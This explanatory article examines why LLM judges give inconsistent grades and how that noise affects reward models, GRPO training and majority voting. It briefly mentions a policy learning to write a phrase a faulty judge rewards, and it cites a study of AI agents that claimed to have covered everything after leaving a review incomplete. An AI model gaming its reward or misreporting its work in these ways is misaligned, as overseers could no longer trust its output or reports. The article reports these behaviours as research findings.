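# Learning from inconsistent feedback by large language models

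## What LLM feedback is and why the same question gets different answers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers use LLMs to answer questions and to grade the work of other AI systems, which they then train on the grades. An LLM that grades is called a *judge*. The system being trained is the *policy*, a rule that turns a prompt or situation into a response or action. Most of the methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries different responses or actions, each receives a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely.

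A judge may grade the same output differently on two occasions. If a developer submits an answer only once and it passes, it might have failed on another try, and the policy learns from whichever grade the judge happened to give. How much harm this does depends on how the grades are used to train the policy and on what causes the differences.

### Four forms of feedback

Suppose the policy has to summarise a one-sentence news item: "On Tuesday the council voted 7–4 to delay repair of the Mill Bridge until spring." It produces four summaries.

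- A: "The council delayed the bridge repair until spring."
- B: "The council cancelled the bridge repair."
- C: "The council put the bridge repair off until March."
- D: "Of the eleven councillors who voted, seven chose to delay the bridge repair until spring."

A and D are faithful to the item. B is plainly wrong, and C names a month that the item never gives.

A judge can grade these with a *score*, say 8 out of 10 for A and 4 for B. It can state a *pairwise preference*, such as "A is better than B." It can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the summary contains only what the item supports. Preferences and yes-or-no answers are both *verdicts*. The judge can also write a *critique*, such as "The council delayed the repair and did not cancel it; replace 'cancelled' with 'delayed until spring'."

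These forms of feedback are not interchangeable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) showed two OpenAI models 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each, and asked which answer was better. He also had the models score each answer separately. On a ten-point scale, the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet both models still picked winners. A forced choice turns a near-tie into a win, so a learner that receives only the winner gets no information about how close the two answers were.

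Developers use LLM judges instead of people mainly because people are slow and expensive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of AI and human feedback, estimated that a preference label costs $0.06 from an LLM and $0.67 from a human annotation service, excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the model. Reinforcement learning also needs many labels. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, used between 2,500 and 6,000 ranked pairs just to teach a simulated agent to reach a goal in small grid-shaped mazes. AI labels are often good enough for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports results suggesting that they can match human labels for summarisation and dialogue.

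A program can check a sum against an answer key or run code against tests, but it can't check an essay this way. For such tasks, the Chinese developer DeepSeek now relies almost entirely on a model as the judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the usual scoring model, which is trained on human labels, with the model in training, which grades responses using written rubrics. This required only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, though it is assessing its own product. Two years earlier, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company was already using a model to grade its own open-ended answers, with voting to make the grades more dependable.

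### How the feedback reaches the learner

One route runs through a *reward model*, a separate network that learns from a pile of preferences to give any output a number. The usual link between preferences and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(score a − score b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of one point gives 0.73, and a gap of three gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

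Training starts from arbitrary scores and corrects them label by label. For each label, the developer computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave that label, and adjusts the network to reduce it. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. The loss is 0.31 if the judge prefers A and 1.31 if the judge prefers B. The gradient on the score gap has a size of one minus the label's probability, which is 0.27 for the expected label and 0.73 for the contrary one. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore moves them almost three times as far as one that agrees with them, whether it provides useful new information or is the judge's mistake.

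Once trained, the reward model can grade any number of new outputs without another call to the judge. The method works for situations as well as texts. Lin and colleagues had an LLM rank which of two consecutive positions of the agent in the maze was closer to completing the task, then fitted the same formula to the rankings. But the reward model learns what the judge prefers, which may differ from what people prefer.

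The other route skips the reward model and feeds scores straight into the update of the policy. A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, 64 in DeepSeek's own runs, and each one gets a score. GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each response:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

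The update makes every token of a response with a positive advantage more probable and every token of one with a negative advantage less probable, within limits that keep the policy from changing too much at once. Older methods trained a second large network to estimate how good a response ought to be. In GRPO the group average does that job, which saves a great deal of computing. (The scores in *DeepSeekMath* came from a reward model, so a developer can also combine the two routes.)

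A judge might score the four summaries 8, 4, 6 and 6, which gives a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.41. If the developer repeats the scoring, the judge might give A a 5 and leave the other scores unchanged.

| Summary | First scoring | Advantage | Second scoring | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (faithful) | 8 | +1.41 | 5 | −0.30 |
| B (wrong) | 4 | −1.41 | 4 | −1.51 |
| C (wrong month) | 6 | 0 | 6 | +0.90 |
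| D (faithful) | 6 | 0 | 6 | +0.90 |

One changed score has altered all four advantages. The policy now moves away from the best summary and towards one with an invented month, even though the judge's score for C did not change.

Yes-or-no verdicts work the same way, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, that if all responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. But if the judge wrongly fails one of four equally good responses, a group that should have had no effect gives three responses an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth −1.73, entirely because of the judge's error.

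### Why repeated calls differ

The most obvious cause is random sampling. An LLM computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a judge assigns 80% to "yes" and 20% to "no", about one call in five will return "no" even though nothing has malfunctioned. A judge that writes out its reasoning first makes hundreds of these draws before it reaches a verdict, and an unlucky early draw can change the rest of the reasoning and therefore the verdict.

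Developers control the draw with a setting called *temperature*. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature makes the most probable token even more likely. At temperature 1, the judge above returns "no" 20% of the time. At 0.5, it does so about 6% of the time. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which more than 95% of repeated calls gave the same verdict at temperature 0, and as few as 70% did at temperature 1.

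Temperature therefore accounts for much of the variation between repeated scores, though its share differs widely between judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLMs that score essays, compared repeated scores at temperature 0.7 with those at 0. The temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation, depending on the judge, and only one judge became fully repeatable at 0.

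Greedy decoding should give the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) tested this by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further splits followed.

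An LLM judge can give different answers to the same question because computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and it splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of the judge's token scores, which can change the token it picks when two are almost tied.

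Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded such a tie in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on. They ran four models under 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size, always with greedy decoding. One small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in the usual 16-bit number format, and did not vary in the 32-bit format. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the card. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this and has the better evidence. A card that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns the same result each time, and when the laboratory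 changed its routines so that batch size no longer affected their results, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

Repeatable routines can remove this variation, but they run more slowly. In a separate speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of normal serving and only one in its deterministic mode. Setting a fixed random seed does not have the same effect because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the arithmetic can still vary when the random draws are fixed. A developer who rents a judge over the internet usually cannot control the arithmetic, so temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers.

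How much this matters for a judge seems to depend on the task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score across three runs at temperature 0. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 essays on a 20-point scale, also at temperature 0, and only about 10% of the marks were identical across runs. Its marks for structured questions were nearly stable. A judge probably faces many more near-ties between marks when giving an essay an overall mark out of 20 than when grading a short answer with a marking scheme.

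In practice, the input also often changes in ways that should make no difference, such as the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions. In Yagubyan's tests, the answer shown first to GPT-4o-mini won the majority of votes on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini showed a weaker lean that could have been chance. When Yagubyan reworded the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases he tried. Lowering the temperature does not fix effects like these. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable two judges' choices within a pair were at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. On the harder questions, the smaller judge's instability score was 0.379 at both the lowest and highest temperatures.

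### Random error and persistent error

Suppose a developer asks one LLM judge five times whether each of three summaries contains only what the news item supports. If the five answers about a summary differ, at least one of them is wrong, but they could all be wrong even if they agree.

| Summary | Right verdict | Five calls | Wrong calls | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (faithful) | yes | yes, yes, yes, yes, yes | 0 | right |
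| C (wrong month) | no | no, yes, no, no, yes | 2 | right |
| D (faithful, reworded) | yes | no, no, no, no, no | 5 | wrong |

The judge's mistakes on C are *random error*. They change from call to call, and averaging reduces them. Its mistake on D is *persistent error*, which repeats on every call, perhaps because the judge looks for the word "eleven" in the item and fails to add seven and four. A hundred more calls would only make the wrong verdict look more certain. The flip rate is the share of calls that disagree with the most common verdict, and it averaged 13.6% in Yagubyan's tests. It is 40% for C and zero for both A and D, so it doesn't distinguish a judge that is always right from one that is always wrong.

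*LLM Judges as Raters* found the persistent kind to be the bigger problem in essay scoring. Nine of its twelve judges reached the audit's reliability threshold with a single call, and the other three needed two. Yet the best judge matched the human score more closely than a second trained human rater did on only one of four essay sets. Each judge had its own bias toward harshness or leniency, which was nearly the same size at temperature 0 as at 0.7, so random token sampling was not the source. The physics essays fit this pattern too. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed most of its marks from run to run but ranked the essays in roughly the same order, and that ranking was almost unrelated to the human one.

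The same cause can produce persistent or random error, depending on the set-up. A judge that favours the first answer it is shown will have a persistent bias towards A if the developer always shows A first. If the developer shuffles the order on every call, the error becomes closer to random, and averaging can remove much of it.

Gupta and Joshi make a related but slightly different distinction. They call an error *systematic* when it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. An error caused by a misprint in the answer key can persist over a hundred calls on one item without being systematic in this sense. Voting won't correct it, but the policy can't learn a trick from it either. If a judge passes anything containing a certain phrase, however, the policy can learn to write that phrase.

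Judges also make two kinds of error. A *false positive* accepts a wrong output, like the two "yes" calls on C. A *false negative* rejects a right one, like all five calls on D. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. (Subtracting both rates from 1 gives J, the Youden index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one.) Gupta and Joshi cite an LLM judge that accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers to a standard set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. On the same set, a simple rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. LLM judges tend to err toward accepting, but there are exceptions. In one test, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

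How such error rates affect training depends on how good the policy already is. If a weak policy gets 20 answers in 100 right, the judge that accepts 33.6% of wrong answers and rejects 16.2% of right ones will accept about 17 right answers and 27 wrong ones, so most of what it rewards is wrong. Once the policy gets 80 in 100 right, the same judge with the same error rates accepts about 67 right answers and 7 wrong ones.

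## How often judges contradict themselves

Published rates of self-contradiction range from less than 1% of verdicts to more than a third of test items. The range comes partly from differences between judges and tasks, and partly from how consistency is measured. The same judge can look much more or less consistent depending on whether researchers report a flip rate, a percentage of unanimous items or a reliability coefficient.

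### Fifty calls on the same question

The simplest measure is the flip rate, which averaged 13.6% across 29 questions in Yagubyan's study. The questions came from ten categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics. Each question came with two answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from the larger GPT-4o. The judges were GPT-4o-mini itself and GPT-4.1-mini, both small models. They compared each pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1 and could also declare a tie.

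The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but few questions were close to these averages, and the medians were only 4% and 6%. According to the per-question lists in the appendix, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 11 questions and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 14 (the summary table has 8 and 10). Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions, or 28%. The highest was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question where its most common verdict was a tie. Yagubyan describes this as worse than an even split, but a judge that picked at random among three verdicts would have a flip rate of about 67%.

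The flip rate also understates how often a second call would contradict the first, because either call can depart from the usual verdict. Yagubyan writes that roughly one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun, which would be true if the first call always gave the usual verdict. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of f, two calls disagree with probability 2f(1 − f), so a flip rate of 20% means that 32% of reruns disagree. Applied to GPT-4o-mini's results question by question, the formula gives a disagreement rate of about 18%.

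When the judges scored the two answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Because the gap is so small, Yagubyan concludes that forcing judges to choose makes them report differences in quality that don't exist. That may be right for the questions with high flip rates, but it fits the unanimous ones less well. Small differences are hard to detect on a scale where nearly everything gets a 9, so fifty identical verdicts could reflect a real but slight advantage, or a fixed bias.

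At temperature 0, with ten calls per question, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions and split evenly on one of them. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to server arithmetic, but answer order could also explain them. He shuffled the order of the two answers between calls, and if he kept doing so at temperature 0, a judge that always picked the first answer would flip half the time even with no randomness in the model.

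Some of the 13.6% average in the main result probably also comes from shuffling the order of the answers. It is hard to tell how much, because the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for GPT-4o-mini's answer. If "A" means GPT-4o-mini's answer, the model's apparent preference for the first answer may be a preference for its own writing, a possibility Yagubyan raises.

Rewording the prompt changed 5 of the 20 majority verdicts (25%). These verdicts came from two judges on ten questions, with 20 calls per prompt. The flip rate changed by an average of 13.4 percentage points, generally upwards. Some of the five changes could be due to chance, because another 20 calls with the original prompt might also have changed the winner where the vote was nearly even. The prompts also differ in more than wording, since only the second tells the judge to think step by step.

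These results cover 29 questions, two judges from one company, and pairs of answers that Yagubyan chose because they were close in quality. He calls the design a stress test and expects fewer flips where one answer is plainly better.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge checks 100 summaries twice and gives the same yes or no on 90 of them. If it passes half the summaries in each run, two unrelated sets of verdicts would differ on about 50, so 10 differences is a good result. If it passes 95 in each run, unrelated sets would differ on only 9.5, and 10 differences is no better than luck. Krippendorff's alpha makes this comparison explicit:

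alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The judge that passes half the summaries has an alpha of 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80, and the one that passes 95% has an alpha of 1 − 0.10/0.095 = −0.05. Perfect repetition gives 1 and random answers give about 0, and researchers commonly require at least 0.8. For an ordered scale, such as marks from 1 to 5, a version of alpha counts a gap of three marks more heavily than a gap of one.

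In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) computed alpha for three open models that each judged the same material three times with random sampling on. In one task, from the benchmark MT-Bench, the judge read two chatbots' conversations with a user and picked the better one or declared a tie. In another, from SummaC, it decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its article.

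| Judge | Alpha, better conversation (MT-Bench) | Alpha, consistent summary (SummaC) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.265 | 0.326 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.507 | 0.628 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.563 | 0.788 |

Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on both tasks, yet it gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Picking randomly among three verdicts would produce the same verdict in all three runs about 11% of the time. On the summaries, Qwen 3's alpha almost reached the usual threshold, while Llama 3.1 was inconsistent on both tasks. Human raters of the same conversations had an alpha of 0.478 with one another. The benchmark contains no repeated ratings by the same person, so this figure does not measure how often individual raters would contradict themselves.

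Haldar and Hockenmaier also switched sampling off, which made each judge give the same answer every time. They report that accuracy on SummaC fell as a result. The losses were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points, none larger than the ordinary variation between sampled runs, so it is safer to say only that repeatability did not improve accuracy.

For numerical scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which in simplified form is

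ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between repeated calls)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the items. When Yagubyan had two judges score each answer 50 times, the ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, differences between repeated scores of the same answer accounted for 44.7% of the variance. These repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.60 points, from which he derives a margin of error of ±1.2 points for a single score. The average gap between two competing answers was at most 0.36 points, so scoring each answer once gives very weak evidence of which is better.

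A low ICC can mean a noisy judge, but it can also mean that the items were similar in quality. Yagubyan's figures imply a variance of 0.36 between repeated calls and only about 0.44 between items, because nearly every answer scored around 9. If the same judge graded answers whose quality varied with a standard deviation of two points, the ICC would be 4 / (4 + 0.36), or 0.92, even with the same noise in its individual scores. Developers who read that a judge is reliable therefore need to know how much the outputs it graded varied in quality, especially if their own policy produces responses that are similar to each other in quality.

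### Stable averages and unstable verdicts

Many reports that a judge is dependable refer to its average score over hundreds of items. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested the judge used in a benchmark that ranks 39 language models for use in German public administration. The judge, GPT-4o mini, scores answers between 0 and 1 on qualities such as factual correctness and faithfulness to a source. They had the judge score 200 answers per task ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed.

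The 95% intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. Summarisation scores for the 39 models ranged from 0.46 to 0.78, so this much variation will not make a weak model look strong. But models next to each other in the ranking differ by only about 0.008 on average. The judge's variation is at least that large, and Dalerci and colleagues advise readers to treat the ranking as broad tiers.

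The scores for individual answers varied more than their mean. Their standard deviation across the ten runs averaged 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality being scored. This is consistent with the smaller variation in the mean. If each of 200 scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in their mean has a standard deviation of 0.05/√200, or about 0.0035, which gives a 95% interval about 0.014 wide. A policy in training learns from the individual scores, so the variation in those scores is the relevant figure for training.

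*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, reports a similar result for a different judge. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, scored 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models five times at temperature 0.7. Each model's average score varied by no more than 0.0017, but 10% to 14% of the answers did not get the same score all five times.

The contrast can be sharper with verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 hard coding and mathematics prompts. Yorke kept the answers fixed, set the temperature to 0, and made all the runs on the same day with one pinned version of the judge. Each run showed the judge every pair in both orders and averaged the two verdicts into a win, a loss or a tie, so shuffled order cannot explain the changes between runs, though it might in Yagubyan's experiment.

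Three identical runs gave GPT-4.1 mini overall scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100. On average, 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between two runs, but the changes largely cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. The small differences in the total still changed GPT-4.1 mini's rank, which was 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models when Yorke scored the runs by the benchmark's own method.

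The judge switched from favoring one model to favoring the other on only 2.0% of the prompts. The other changed verdicts moved into or out of a tie. If a developer turns such verdicts into training preferences and discards the ties, rerunning the judge would mostly change which pairs enter the training set and would seldom reverse a label. When the judge has to choose a winner every time, any changed verdict reverses a label.

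### What makes a reversal more likely

The best-documented predictor of a changed verdict is how close the judge rated the two answers. Yorke coded verdicts from −2, a strong preference for o3-mini, to +2, a strong preference for GPT-4.1 mini, and used a separate run to measure each prompt's distance from zero. Prompts at zero changed outcome in 43.4% of reruns, compared with 33.8% at a distance of 0.5, 17.6% at 1, and about 5% at 1.5 and 2. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a score near the line between a win and a tie needs only a small change to cross it.

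Yorke chose two models with nearly equal published results, which raised the overall rate. According to Yorke's summary, Ayyagari's *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 and found that 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts changed, again mainly in close cases.

Two answers that a judge finds hard to rank may still differ clearly in quality. Yorke had correct answers for almost none of the prompts, so the experiment cannot distinguish pairs of equal quality from pairs whose difference the judge failed to detect reliably. This matters for training because a random choice between equally good answers adds noise. When one answer is right and the other is wrong, a random choice also loses information that a better judge could have provided.

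A judge's consistency also depends on the criterion. Haldar and Hockenmaier had their three models rate summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, with a separate call for each. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 repeated their ratings fairly well on coherence and factual consistency but very poorly on fluency. Human experts agreed with one another more on fluency (an alpha of 0.588) than on relevance (0.398), so the poor result on fluency is hard to explain as a matter of taste. Another possible reason is that most of the summaries were fluent, which would leave little real variation for alpha to measure.

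In Yagubyan's experiment, the type of question explained about 31% of the variation in flip rates between questions. Both judges' flip rates stayed below 5% on knowledge and role-play questions, but on coding questions they averaged 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini. With only two to four questions per category, though, the differences between categories were not statistically significant for either judge.

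Even a weak judge can be consistent when the question is narrow enough. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, asked three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to pick the best of five responses, 100 times per question. They measured consistency with McDonald's omega, another coefficient on which 1 means perfect consistency. With sampling on, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. When the same models marked an answer right or wrong with the correct answer in the prompt, it was about 0.99. Omega was designed for numerical scores and these judges chose among letters, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the difference between the two tasks is large.

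The format of the reply also affects how often a judge contradicts itself. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 under eight sets of instructions. In the four that had it reason before giving a verdict, between 17.7% and 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% in the four that asked for the verdict alone. A likely explanation is that a longer reply has more points where tokens are nearly tied and the choice between them can change the conclusion. Yagubyan's step-by-step prompt generally raised his flip rates too, which fits this explanation.

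The verdict-only judge was more repeatable, but the experiment doesn't show that it was more often right, so its repeatability is not a good reason to stop judges from reasoning. Under the benchmark's usual criteria, the verdict-only instructions also left out the steps of writing a reference answer and looking for errors, and they raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. Some of those ties may hide a bias toward the first answer. A judge that picks the first answer in both orders contradicts itself within the run, but Yorke's averaging records a tie.

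The same item can be stable for one judge and unstable for another. Yagubyan's two judges had almost identical average flip rates, yet on one mathematics question GPT-4o-mini's rate was 46% and GPT-4.1-mini's was zero. On one writing question, GPT-4o-mini only slightly favored one answer, while GPT-4.1-mini chose the other all 50 times. A developer therefore cannot use one judge's flip rate to decide which items are inherently ambiguous.

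Haldar and Hockenmaier suggest that newer and larger models are more consistent. Their results support this for newer models but not for larger ones. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three models on both tasks in the table, has 32 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1, the least consistent, has 70 billion.

### Frontier judges of 2026

Most of the judges discussed so far are small models or at least a year old. In the few measurements available, recent frontier models repeat their judgments much more reliably, but mostly under easier conditions.

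The most consistent verdicts come from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a review incomplete. The judge had to decide whether the agent admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed to have covered everything. Eight calls with identical input all agreed on 91.1% of the cases, and the mean flip rate was about 2.3%, a sixth of the rate in Yagubyan's experiment. Close cases again accounted for much of the disagreement. In 43 of the 69 cases without a unanimous verdict, the calls split between failing to mention the gap and making a false claim, which are hard to tell apart when an agent's wording is vague. But sorting reports into three defined categories is easier than choosing between two good essays, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement is due to the model.

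*Reliability without Validity* measured alpha between repeated runs on open-ended choices for 16 judges, each run three to five times at temperature 0. Alpha averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set of pairs with objectively correct answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 0.977 on MT-Bench and 0.978 on JudgeBench.

These values are far above the 0.265 to 0.563 that Haldar and Hockenmaier found on MT-Bench, but newer models are not the main reason. Qwen 3 8B, a smaller relative of their steadiest judge and just as old, reached 0.992 in the later study. The set-ups differ in two ways that favour repetition: the later study turned off random sampling, and it suppressed the built-in reasoning of the models that have it. (Qwen 3 8B also leaned heavily towards answers in one position, so its consistency is no sign of good judgment.)

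*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of how judges check whether documents are current, resent some of its prompts after changing the technical form of its requests. This changed 7 of 1,152 scores for GPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 1% at most. The rate could be higher if every prompt were resent, and the new form of request may have caused some of the changes.

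There seems to be no published flip rate for a 2026 frontier model that reasons at length, with sampling on, and chooses repeatedly between two good answers to an open-ended question. Older judges were least consistent under roughly these conditions, which often arise in training because a policy's responses to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality.

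## What repeated voting removes and what it leaves

A developer whose judge gives inconsistent answers can ask the same question several times and take the majority verdict or average the scores. Repetition reduces random error at a rate that two formulas predict. It does not reduce persistent error, and on items that the judge usually gets wrong, a majority verdict is wrong more often than a single call.

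### When a majority beats a single call

Take the summary that names a month the news item never gives, and a judge that correctly rejects it on 60% of calls. With three calls, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). The total is 0.648, so two extra calls raise the accuracy from 60% to about 65%. For any odd number of calls k, and a probability p that each call is right,

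P(majority right) = sum of choose(k, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(k − m) over every m above k/2

where choose(k, m) is the number of ways to pick m calls out of k. At p = 0.6, five calls give 68% and eleven give 75%.

Majority voting improves slowly as calls are added because the share of right votes scatters around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k), and halving that scatter takes four times as many calls. The number of calls needed therefore depends mostly on how far p is from one half. At p = 0.9, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 65 calls at p = 0.6 and about 420 at p = 0.54.

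By the same formula, majority voting lowers accuracy when each call is right less than half the time. If each call is right 40% of the time, a majority vote over five calls is right 32% of the time, and a vote over eleven is right 25% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the calls are independent. At temperature 0 the verdicts mostly repeat, so five votes are little more useful than one. A developer who wants to use voting has to leave random sampling on or change something irrelevant between calls, such as the order of the answers.

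### Averaging scores

For numerical scores, the corresponding result is the Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a longer exam would be. It splits each score into a lasting part, with variance T between items, and a fresh error on each call, with variance E, so the intraclass correlation of a single call is r = T / (T + E). Averaging k calls leaves T alone and divides E by k:

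reliability of the mean = T / (T + E/k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (Del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark language models' plans for an asteroid-mining mission against 26 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini marked 20 of the plans five times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.748 for one call, from which the Spearman–Brown formula gives (5 × 0.748) / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 0.937 for the mean of five. The paper reports the same figure, but the match confirms only the arithmetic, since both reported correlations come from the same variance estimates.

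Rearranged, the formula shows that reaching a reliability of R takes R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)) calls. To reach 0.9 on Yagubyan's set of answers, the two judges he tested would need about seven calls (GPT-4o-mini) and three calls (GPT-4.1-mini).

Reliability here means only that the lasting part of the scores, which includes any lasting bias, is larger than the fresh error. Del Campo and colleagues also had four models mark the same 40 drafts, ten written by each model. GPT-5's drafts averaged 10.75 out of 26 when GPT-5 marked them and 19.75 when Gemini 3 Pro did. Calling either judge more times would measure that judge's average more precisely but would not remove the nine-point gap. Del Campo and colleagues conclude that the relative standing of the models is stable across judges, but the two Gemini judges ranked o3's drafts first and the two OpenAI judges ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro's first. With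 ten drafts per model, some of this disagreement may be chance.

### Why more votes can lower accuracy

A real judge's probability p of being right varies from item to item. Suppose each call is right with probability 0.9 on 80% of items and with probability 0.3 on the other 20%, perhaps because the judge tends to misread something in those items.

| Calls per item | Majority right, easier items | Majority right, harder items | Right overall |
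|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% |
| 11 | 100.0% | 7.8% | 81.5% |
| 51 | 100.0% | 0.1% | 80.0% |

Overall accuracy peaks at five calls. After that, accuracy on the easier items barely rises, while accuracy on the harder ones keeps falling. With enough calls, overall accuracy settles at 80%, the share of items on which the judge is right more often than not.

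By contrast, a judge that was right 78% of the time on every item would reach 92.6% accuracy with a majority vote over five calls and 98.1% with eleven. The two judges have the same single-call accuracy, so a developer cannot use that figure to predict whether voting will help. The developer has to call the judge several times on items with known answers and see how often the majority is wrong.

Voting also hides disagreement between calls. On the harder items, a developer who looks at ten separate calls sees a split of about seven to three, which shows that the verdict is uncertain. A developer who sees only the result of 51 votes gets the wrong verdict, and would almost certainly get it again by repeating all 51.

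### How many votes in practice

To measure how quickly a majority becomes stable as verdicts are added, Yagubyan drew smaller random samples from each judge's 50 verdicts on a question and counted how often a sample's majority matched the majority of all 50.

| Questions | Votes for a 90% match | Votes for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| Flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

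A single vote matched 86.6% of the time. According to the paper's abstract, a 95% match on high-variance questions requires 15 votes, but according to the results section, 15 votes reach only 90% on them. The high vote requirements make sense because some of these questions split almost evenly. On two of them, GPT-4o-mini gave its most common verdict in only 54% of calls, and at that rate the formula for two verdicts requires about 420 votes.

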